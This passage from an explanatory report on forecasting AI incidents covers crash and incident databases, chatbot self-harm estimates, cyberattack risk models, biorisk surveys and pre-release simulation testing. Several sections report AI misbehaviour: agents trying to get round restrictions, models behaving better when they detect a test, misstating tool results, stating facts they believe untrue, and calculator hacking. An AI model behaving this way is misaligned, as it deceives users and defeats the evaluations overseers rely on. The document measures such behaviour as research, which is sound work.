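Abraham and colleagues then tested something less demanding than a match between counts. They define six phases that a type of incident can be in, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A rule assigns each month to a phase according to how high the count is and whether it is rising. They applied the rule to both series and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

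**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).**

The phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have matched 9.7%. Kappa was therefore 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (They give the number of months as 85, although January 2019 to February 2025 is 74.)

The method guaranteed some of this disagreement. In 46 of the 85 months the database had no incident, so the rule assigned "no evidenced occurrence", a phase it never assigned to the DMV data. Those months couldn't match, which limited kappa to about 0.4 at most. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against roughly 8 expected by chance. Agreement in those months was somewhat better than the overall kappa of 0.062, but still far too weak to infer the course of collisions from the news-based record.

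The two series also cover different events. The DMV counts collisions in California that are too minor for newspapers to report, while the database includes incidents in other states and incidents involving Teslas with a human driver in charge. Given these differences, the low kappa doesn't prove that the database is a poor record of the incidents it is meant to cover, but it does show that a forecast of the database's count is not a forecast of collisions.

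The clearest example is Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV data then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AI Incident Database recorded more incidents on average in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. A trend fitted to the database would have risen while a large part of the fleet was off the road.

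### What expert reading added

Abraham and colleagues then read the database's entries, removed incidents involving Teslas, and looked at which companies were operating where. They found three turning points for California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the arrival of a second large operator, and Cruise's exit after October 2023. They say expert reading recovers boundaries between periods that statistical analysis does not identify.

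That claim goes further than the evidence supports. The experts were the researchers themselves, and they chose their dates in a study that also analysed the DMV reports. Anyone who follows self-driving cars already knows what happened to Cruise. The nearest breaks their software found in the DMV data were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months from the experts' dates, and the 2016 turning point came before the comparison began. A proper test would ask readers who hadn't seen the mandatory data to date the turning points in a place whose history they didn't know, and to write those dates down before comparing them with the data.

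The reading also depended on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in incidents mostly follow changes in miles driven. That is reasonable for a careful operator in a fixed area. But it means the method can detect a new fleet but not a bad software update, and Abraham and colleagues accept that it identified changes in deployment rather than in risk. This is still useful to a forecaster, because the entries name companies and cities, which a monthly total leaves out, and those names show where to look for exposure data.

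### Chatbots and self-harm

Most uses of AI have no equivalent of the DMV. Mengesha and colleagues show what an analyst can do without one. They begin with a precise question: among conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm, in how many does the AI system encourage it or fail to discourage it? They then estimate the answer for 2024 and 2025 from published figures:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States.
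2. ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI chatbots fell from around 75% to around 60%. Scaling up to all chatbots gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every week gives the exposure.
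4. From OpenAI's test results, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

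Harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level, but total harm rose because exposure tripled. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating".

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Users of other chatbots behave like users of ChatGPT, and US users like those elsewhere. Companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may be quite different.
- The 0.15% that OpenAI reported in October 2025 also held throughout 2024. If people have become more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure more than tripled.
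- Each user with such a conversation in a given week had exactly one.
- Other companies' chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT, and became safer at the same time.
- OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" conversations, represent ordinary ones. There were no results for models older than GPT-4o, so its results stand in for theirs.
- Users stayed with ChatGPT's default model, and user numbers followed a straight line between the published figures.

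Some of these assumptions matter more than others. The estimate of harmful conversations is the estimate of all relevant conversations multiplied by the share that went badly, so an error in the number of users changes both estimates and largely cancels out of the rate. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. An independent sample of real conversations would do much more to confirm it than a better count of users would.

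Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. For each estimate of harm, 95% of the draws fall within a factor of two of the estimate, and for each estimate of exposure, 95% fall within a factor of 1.5. The simulation gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", the label for a rise in both exposure and harm per exposure.

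With these inputs, about 82% of draws are mitigating and about 14% are escalating. The weights above differ from these shares because a further step moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements. If harm could be off by a factor of three, the weight on "mitigating" would drop to about 39%. The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, even though both contain the same user numbers.

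The yearly totals also don't show a reversal during 2025, a limitation that Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge in their method. Monthly figures calculated from their inputs show harmful conversations rising to around 640,000 in July 2025, then falling to about 130,000 in December, close to the January 2024 level. A persistence forecast for 2026 gives 4 million if it repeats the 2025 total, but only about 1.5 million if it repeats December's pace.

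The incident databases contain deaths, lawsuits and safety tests, while the question was about millions of private conversations. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A similar search of the OECD's monitor found 8 and 77. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left the researchers with one person's case in the OECD's entries for 2024 and three cases for 2025. We would learn very little about how those private conversations are going by extending the sixfold or tenfold growth in entries.

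### Why deliberate attacks resist this method

Self-harm conversations build up through ordinary use, and companies count their users, so user counts can serve as the denominator for a rate. With scams, an analyst may know something about the successes but can't calculate a success rate, because criminals don't publish how many people they tried to cheat, and people who ignore a scam seldom report it.

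Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In yearly breach reports by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers think the fall is noise, partly because a different mix of organisations contributes data each year. No source recorded which breaches involved AI or how many attacks failed, and the researchers declined to give a classification.

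The number of people harmed by investment scams that use deepfakes is also hard to estimate. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But older surveys suggest that only around 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or consumer body. Estimates based on the matching incidents in the AI Incident Database range from 23 to 970,166 victims in 2025.

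The number of Americans online barely changes, so if an analyst uses it as the exposure, any rise in victims will look like a rise in danger per person, whether scammers contacted twice as many people or fooled twice as many of those they contacted. A forecaster needs to know which happened, because cheaper AI tools would increase the number of attempts, while more convincing fakes would increase the success rate. Exposure and hazard rate also don't change independently, because attackers respond to defences. If a bank blocks one kind of call, they may call more often or move to another bank.

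### When people search harder

A count can also rise because the method of finding incidents has improved. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, collects examples of AI systems that deceive users or get round their instructions. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory defines an incident as a case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. It recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June.

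The Observatory's researchers find these cases in posts on X, where people share screenshots and transcripts of AI conversations. According to Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), a blog post about the Observatory's first study, software screened 183,420 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and kept 698 incidents. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase. If those figures are right, the four months in between averaged about 80 incidents, and most of the growth came at the end.

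The screening kept roughly one post in 260, so if the software wrongly accepted just one in a thousand, more than a quarter of the 698 would be false alarms. A slightly looser filter could therefore produce a large rise in the count with no change in how AI systems behave.

The researchers checked whether people were simply talking more. General negative discussion of AI grew 1.3-fold over the same period, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. Posts that discussed scheming grew 1.7-fold. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise by 1.7 leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold, which is good evidence that increased discussion alone doesn't explain the trend. But the remaining rise could come from people giving more work to AI agents, which have more chances to misbehave than a chatbot that only answers questions, or from users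 learning that a screenshot of a disobedient agent attracts attention. To find the hazard rate, the Observatory would need to know how many hours of agent work its posters had supervised.

The July figure is hard to reconcile with the title of the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because a count just over 300 would be slightly below the 319 that Intelligibberish gives for March. "Record" may refer to the size of the jump from June, or the Observatory may have changed its method since the spring. If the method changed, the two figures don't belong on the same graph.

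AI developers can create even larger jumps by reviewing their old logs. Suppose a company reviews 40,000 old agent sessions in September and finds that an agent tried to get round a restriction in 2,000 of them. A count by discovery date adds all 2,000 to September, although none of them happened then. Counting by event date instead raises the totals for earlier months, and the latest months look safe only because nobody has reviewed them yet.

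Unlike the Observatory, the company knows how many sessions it searched. It can draw a random sample of the same size from each month's sessions and run the same detector on every sample. A rise in the share of bad sessions means its agents are misbehaving more often. If the share stays level while the number of bad sessions found rises, the company is running more sessions or searching more of them.

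## Building a forecast for a stated deployment scenario

A forecaster who has separated exposure from hazard rate in past data can choose future values for each and work out the incidents that would follow. Under scenario s, the expected number of incidents in year t is

**expected incidents(t, s) = sum over types of use of [exposure(t, s) × hazard rate(t, s)].**

If the forecast is for the number of recorded incidents, each term in the sum also needs its own reporting probability, because journalists and regulators are far more likely to hear about some kinds of incident than others.

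The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the class of incident and write down what counts as one.
2. List the variables that drive it, such as the number of users, how much the AI may do without asking, its capability, its safeguards and the rules on reporting.
3. Write a path for each variable, with a value for every year up to the forecast year.
4. Divide use into types that differ in danger, and give each type a hazard rate.
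5. Multiply exposure by hazard rate for each type and add the results.
6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation over the plausible ranges of the inputs, and report the spread.

In their second year, the booking agents from the earlier example handled 600 million conversations and caused 600 incidents. Suppose staff approved every charge in 500 million of those conversations, and the agents caused 0.6 incidents per million. In the other 100 million, the agents charged customers without approval, up to a limit, and caused 3 incidents per million. In a slow scenario for year 3, companies expand both uses a little. In a fast scenario, most companies stop approving charges, and some remove the limit.

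| Type of use | Hazard rate (per million) | Conversations, slow | Incidents, slow | Conversations, fast | Incidents, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve each charge | 0.6 | 600 million | 360 | 300 million | 180 |
| Agent charges up to a limit | 3 | 150 million | 450 | 600 million | 1,800 |
| Agent charges without a limit | 12 | 0 | 0 | 100 million | 1,200 |
| Total | | 750 million | 810 | 1,000 million | 3,180 |

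The fast scenario has a third more conversations than the other but almost four times as many incidents. Applying year 2's average of one incident per million conversations to the fast scenario's billion conversations would give 1,000 incidents, less than a third of the total in the table. If each incident has a 10% chance of being recorded, the expected recorded counts are 318 for the fast scenario and 81 for the other.

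The 12 is the least reliable number in the table. No company has yet let its agents charge without a limit, so no record contains that rate. The forecaster has to take it from a similar use, measure it by testing the agents before release, or ask experts.

### Units of exposure and changing hazard rates

User numbers are the easiest measure of exposure to find because companies publish them, but one user may send a single message a week while another runs agents all day. Messages or conversations track use more closely. For agents, hours of work are usually better, since one instruction can start a task that takes two minutes or two days. Suppose the average agent session grows from ten minutes to two hours and the incident rate per hour stays the same. Incidents per session then rise about twelvefold, and a forecaster who counts sessions will conclude that the agents have become more dangerous.

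Hazard rates can also fall as companies learn from failures. A simple way to model this is to let the rate drop by a fixed share r each time cumulative exposure doubles:

**hazard rate = starting rate × (1 − r)^(number of doublings).**

The booking agents' incident rate halved while their cumulative conversations doubled twice, from 200 million to 800 million, so r, the fall in the rate per doubling, is about 29%. The slow scenario adds a little less than another doubling, which would cut its 810 incidents to about 580. But we can't tell from two years of data whether the companies learned anything or just changed how they used the agents.

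Greater autonomy has the opposite effect, because an agent that acts alone can do more harm before anyone notices. Both effects can occur at once. If all three rates in the table fell by a quarter, every type of use would be safer, but the fast scenario would still average 2.4 incidents per million conversations, more than double the year 2 average.

### Variables that move together

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident of knowing exposure to within a factor of three in either direction, and equally confident about the hazard rate, with both errors normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are unrelated, the forecast of incidents is good to within a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power √2). If they are perfectly correlated, the factor is 9, and sampling the two inputs independently would make the interval much too narrow.

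Errors in different variables are often in the same direction because the variables share a cause. For example, a more capable AI system attracts more customers, who trust it with riskier work. Errors can also offset each other, as when a run of incidents leads companies to restrict their agents. A forecaster can account for these links by sampling the shared cause first, then sampling the other variables from ranges consistent with it. The simulation should combine very capable agents with low customer use only as often as the forecaster thinks that combination would occur.

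### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carried out this kind of calculation for criminals and states that use AI to attack computer systems. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. For each kind of attack, they estimate four factors:

**expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.**

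The first two factors together are the exposure, and the probability of success is the hazard rate. Exposure times hazard rate gives the expected number of successful attacks, which is what a forecaster of incidents needs. Multiplying that number by damage converts it into dollars.

Murray and colleagues built nine such models by combining types of attacker, target and method. The models cover amateur invoice fraud, data theft with bought passwords, phishing by gangs that sell stolen logins, attacks that flood a company's servers, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of a regional power network, sabotage of a large power network, and state espionage against arms makers. The researchers kept only attacks that were already common or realistic and in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. The nine results therefore can't be added up to give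 total cyber risk or used to estimate how AI affects the average attack.

The model of ransomware attacks on small firms is an example of how the baseline numbers are estimated. Ransomware locks a firm's files until the firm pays, and the gangs in this model also steal the data and threaten to publish it. To estimate how many such gangs would exist without useful AI, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups and individuals that rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of around ten people, 40% of those gangs target small firms, 40% of the gangs targeting small firms both lock and steal data, and 29% of that smaller group break in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

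The number of attempts is less certain. Estimates are 150 a year based on a gang's working hours, 350 based on records of past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang together. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running their code once inside, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on through nine uncertain steps. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. This doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

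Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% success rate would carry out 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, the damage comes to $102 million. This is fewer than 13 successes per gang, but Murray and colleagues interpret past records as showing three or four per person, or about 35 for a gang of ten. Some of the "people" in those records may really be gangs, which would explain the gap. Still, successful attacks are easier to observe than failed ones, so it would be safer to estimate the number of successes first and then work out what number of attempts and success rate would produce it.

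### Making AI capability the condition

To move from the baseline to a world with capable AI, Murray and colleagues represent each model as a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it, and every quantity has a probability distribution given the ones that point to it. Scores on two benchmarks are at the top. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies paid researchers to find. The user states the scenario by setting these scores, and the distributions of the other quantities change to match.

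In the ransomware model, five factors, including the number of gangs and the chance that an attacker gets in, depend on BountyBench, and five depend on Cybench. Some of these links are weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the chance that a victim pays depends on Cybench mainly because some of its puzzles involve encryption. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that ransom payments may have little to do with either benchmark.

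The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve in response, so the scenario is narrower than "AI reaches this score".

### Asking experts for hazard rates

No dataset shows how much more often a ransomware attack succeeds when the gang's AI can solve a given puzzle, so Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate it. They approached 43, and nine took part in a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. The study covered only the model of ransomware against small firms.

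For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Letting experts state their own confidence tends to reduce the bias that appears when a researcher asks for a 90% interval. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, experienced forecasters led a workshop where the experts compared their reasons.

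Murray and colleagues turned each answer into a probability distribution. For unbounded quantities, such as the number of gangs, they used the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and whose mean is

**mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6.**

With a minimum of 0, a best guess of 10 and a maximum of 50, the mean is 15. Experts usually report the most likely value, so a forecaster who multiplies the experts' best guesses for several quantities skewed like this one will underestimate the expected total.

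The simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's answers. An expert who thinks AI will attract many new gangs may also think it will make each gang more successful, and this method keeps those two opinions together. Drawing each factor from a different expert would average out the differences between experts and make the final range too narrow.

Many of the disagreements were about which obstacle holds criminals back. On the number of gangs, some experts argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is being accepted by a group, which AI can't help with. (LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.) Others expected newcomers to use old, freely available ransomware without joining a group. On the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI could speed up the technical work but disagreed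 about whether gangs would want the extra police attention that more attempts would bring.

The answers varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one. For quantities, the spread also widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer at every capability level for one factor.

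For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security specialists with different backgrounds. On ransomware against small firms, where they could compare the two, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the AI's. Disagreement this large means that the results for the other eight models depend heavily on who or what does the estimating, though closer agreement wouldn't have shown that either group was right.

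### Results at three levels of capability

Murray and colleagues ran the models at a baseline without useful AI, at the level of the best AI systems of October 2025, and at a "saturated" level where AI can reliably solve the benchmarks' tasks. They publish the individual factors for ransomware against small firms. The first three rows below give the most likely values. The baseline values are the researchers' own estimates, and those for the other two levels come from the AI estimators. The chance of success is the product of the most likely values of the steps.

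| | Baseline | October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | about 280 | about 620 |

Each factor rises only modestly from the baseline to the saturated level, but together they produce almost five times as many successful attacks, so a forecast based on any single factor would miss most of the change.

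These totals are rough, because multiplying the most likely values for each step doesn't give the most likely total. For October 2025, this multiplication gives an 11% chance of success, but the most common result in Murray and colleagues' simulation is 1.6%. With nine uncertain steps, the attackers usually do much worse than the most likely value on at least one, which lowers the total.

The simulated annual damage has a very wide range:

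| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline figure of $102 million is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million for October 2025 is the peak of a simulated distribution, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. Multiplying best guesses for October 2025 gives about $260 million. The safest comparison is between the means of simulated distributions, which Murray and colleagues use to compare the levels.

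On that measure, expected damage at the October 2025 level was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional increase in amateur invoice fraud. Expected damage rose again at the saturated level. No single factor drove the increase across all the models, and attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected damage fell. The AI estimators' stated reason was that the tools of the time would slow or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess is unchanged. In the PERT example above, replacing the range of 0 to 50 with one of 5 to 15 lowers the mean from 15 to 10, with the best guess still at 10. At least part of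 the fall therefore reflects how the AI estimators set their ranges.

Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative rather than as a forecast of real risk in the coming years, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For the model with published factors, the top of the October 2025 range is about 200 times the bottom. That range covers only uncertainty about the *expected* damage. A forecaster who wanted a prediction interval for one year would also have to simulate how many attacks succeed and how costly each one is.

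### Checking whether the condition has been met

The October 2025 level no longer describes current AI, so anyone using these models now has to place newer systems on the scale. This is harder than looking up a score because the models assume that a system that can solve one task can also solve every easier one, but real systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones.

For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest and added up the ranks of those the best system had solved. The five tasks it solved ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, for a total of 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had three attempts at each task, which inflates its result. But the public leaderboard lacked results for newer systems, which probably made the level for October 2025 too low.

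To reach the saturated level, an AI system must solve a very hard task from each benchmark, and every easier task, on the first attempt. A high score on Cybench alone isn't enough, because half the factors in the ransomware model depend on BountyBench. A forecaster needs results for individual tasks on both benchmarks, but companies often publish only an overall percentage.

Even a system that solves every task would not bring about the scenario by itself, because criminals also need access to it. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets round the safeguards. That factor should apply only to the *increase* in attacks, since gangs without the system will carry on as before. With a probability of 30%, the 128 baseline attacks would rise by 30% of the difference between 128 and 620, to about 275. Multiplying the whole 620 by 30% would give 186,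 which wrongly assumes that the safeguards also prevent 70% of the baseline attacks.

### Epidemic risk as a conditional survey

Experts can also estimate the total directly, without dividing it into factors. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, they asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The participants then estimated how that risk would change if large language models gained particular abilities, and if governments or companies adopted particular safeguards.

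*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of experts with thirteen capability scenarios. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year and the risk given certain capabilities at 1.5%. One of those capabilities, according to the abstract, was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

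The expected number of epidemics would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per century. Unlike the ransomware estimates, these figures don't show which factor accounts for the fivefold increase. An expert might expect more people to try to cause an epidemic, or a larger share of attempts to succeed, and these call for different safeguards. If a new study showed that AI gives amateurs little help in the laboratory, nobody could tell how much to lower the estimate of 1.5 epidemics per century.

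Such figures also allow a consistency test. The overall risk can't be smaller than the probability that the capability arrives multiplied by the risk if it does. If an expert means 0.3% as a forecast across all possible futures and gives 1.5% with the capability, they can't consistently think the capability is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the 0.3% describes a world without the capability, there is no such limit, so a survey needs to define its baseline precisely. The test applies to each person's answers, and group medians can fail it even if every individual passes.

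A third forecast lies between a direct estimate and a full decomposition. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events to convert AI test results into an annual risk. In its scenario, AI helps science graduates plan an attack and raises the share who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That figure matters as much as the 1.0%, and a reader can dispute either separately. The 1.0% can't be used to check the survey's 1.5%, because lone attackers are only one way for people to cause an epidemic.

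### From conditional forecasts to one distribution

To get one unconditional forecast from several conditional ones, the forecaster gives each scenario a probability and takes a weighted sum:

**P(n incidents) = sum over scenarios of [P(scenario) × P(n incidents given the scenario)].**

If the slow scenario for the booking agents has a probability of 70% and the fast one 30%, the expected recorded count is 0.7 × 81 + 0.3 × 318, or about 152. If counts vary only by chance within each scenario, a count near 152 is very unlikely, because nearly all the probability lies close to 81 or 318 and almost none between 110 and 260. The 90% prediction interval runs from about 68 to 335, but a forecaster who reports only that interval doesn't show readers that counts in the middle are very unlikely.

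The variance shows where the uncertainty comes from:

**total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance of the scenario means.**

Here the first term is about 150 and the second about 11,800, so almost 99% of the variance comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Better estimates of the scatter within each scenario would barely improve the forecast. In practice the hazard rates are uncertain too, which widens both peaks and may merge them.

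For the weighted sum to work, the scenarios must not overlap and must cover every possible future. The exact path in a written scenario will almost certainly not happen, so each scenario has to represent a range of futures. "Fast" could mean any future where agents charge customers without approval in more than half of conversations, and "slow" could mean all the rest. Any future that neither scenario describes well, such as a ban on booking agents, needs a separate scenario.

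Murray and colleagues' networks can take a probability for each benchmark level, but in their published results they fix the level and don't estimate how likely it is. A forecaster can have good reasons to leave that probability out. A company deciding whether to remove its agents' spending limits needs to know what would happen in each case, and the probability that it will remove them doesn't help it decide. There may also be no past frequency on which to base a probability for a technology that companies have never deployed. And readers who see a single weighted average tend to forget the assumptions that produced it.

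An insurer still has to set one price for next year before knowing which scenario will occur. If the forecaster gives no probabilities, the insurer has to supply them, usually with less knowledge of the subject. If the forecaster publishes the probabilities beside the conditional forecasts, the company can ignore them, and an insurer who thinks the fast scenario is as likely as the slow one can replace the expected count of 152 with 200.

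## Estimating failures per use before release

A new model, like the booking agents that charge without a limit, has no record to estimate a hazard rate from. But its developer can run it many times before release and measure the failures per use.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result one time in twenty is the solution to

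**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.**

If a developer runs n tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give the same figure in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, where they state that 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one event if the true rate is about 0.003%. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

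The bound is different from a best guess, which forecasters often calculate by treating the tests as if they had produced half a failure. Here that gives 5,000 failures in a billion uses. A forecaster who reports only one of these numbers should say which it is, because they differ by a factor of six even though they come from the same tests.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half, the bound doubles to 60,000. Repeating prompts also weakens the result. A developer who runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each gets 100,000 results but has tested only 1,000 prompts, so as many as 3 in 1,000 of the prompts people use could still trigger a failure every time.

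The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble real use. Developers usually pick test prompts because they are difficult or dangerous, so the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary users. AI models can also often distinguish tests from real conversations, and may behave better when they detect a test. When researchers at OpenAI asked the company's GPT-5.2 model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test suite as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones.

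### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI's answer, published in June 2026, is to test a new model on conversations that people have already had with an old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
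2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run software over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each category of misbehaviour, then grade the replies. The share that fails is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

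GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to its figure for real ones.

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Its rates cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they exclude business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and companies that build their own products on the models.

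Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. An AI grader judged only the last reply in each conversation.

### The comparison with persistence

The main test was whether these forecasts were better than a persistence forecast, which here sets each rate for GPT-5.4 equal to the rate observed for GPT-5.2. For a category with K failing replies among N, the error score of a forecast p is

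**−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N.**

A forecast gets a low score if it assigned a high probability to the observed count. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 (persistence) | Simulation | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
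| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation had a lower error score than persistence in 11 of the 20 categories, but its mean score across all 20 was no lower (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

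A few categories determine the mean, because the score gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation gained about as much on invented tool results as it lost on untrue facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Correcting one figure also changed the result. Because of a copying error, the researchers had originally registered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Before they corrected this and another mistake, the simulation was ahead in 12 categories and had the better mean score, though still not by a convincing margin (p = 0.20).

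Williams and colleagues also split the categories by how much the rate had changed, this time measuring error as the ratio between forecast and outcome. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. They conclude that simulation is most useful for large changes, which also matter most to release decisions.

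That split favours the simulation, because it selects the categories in which persistence was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasters also can't use it before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change. They do know which changes the simulation predicts. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories and beat persistence in four of them.

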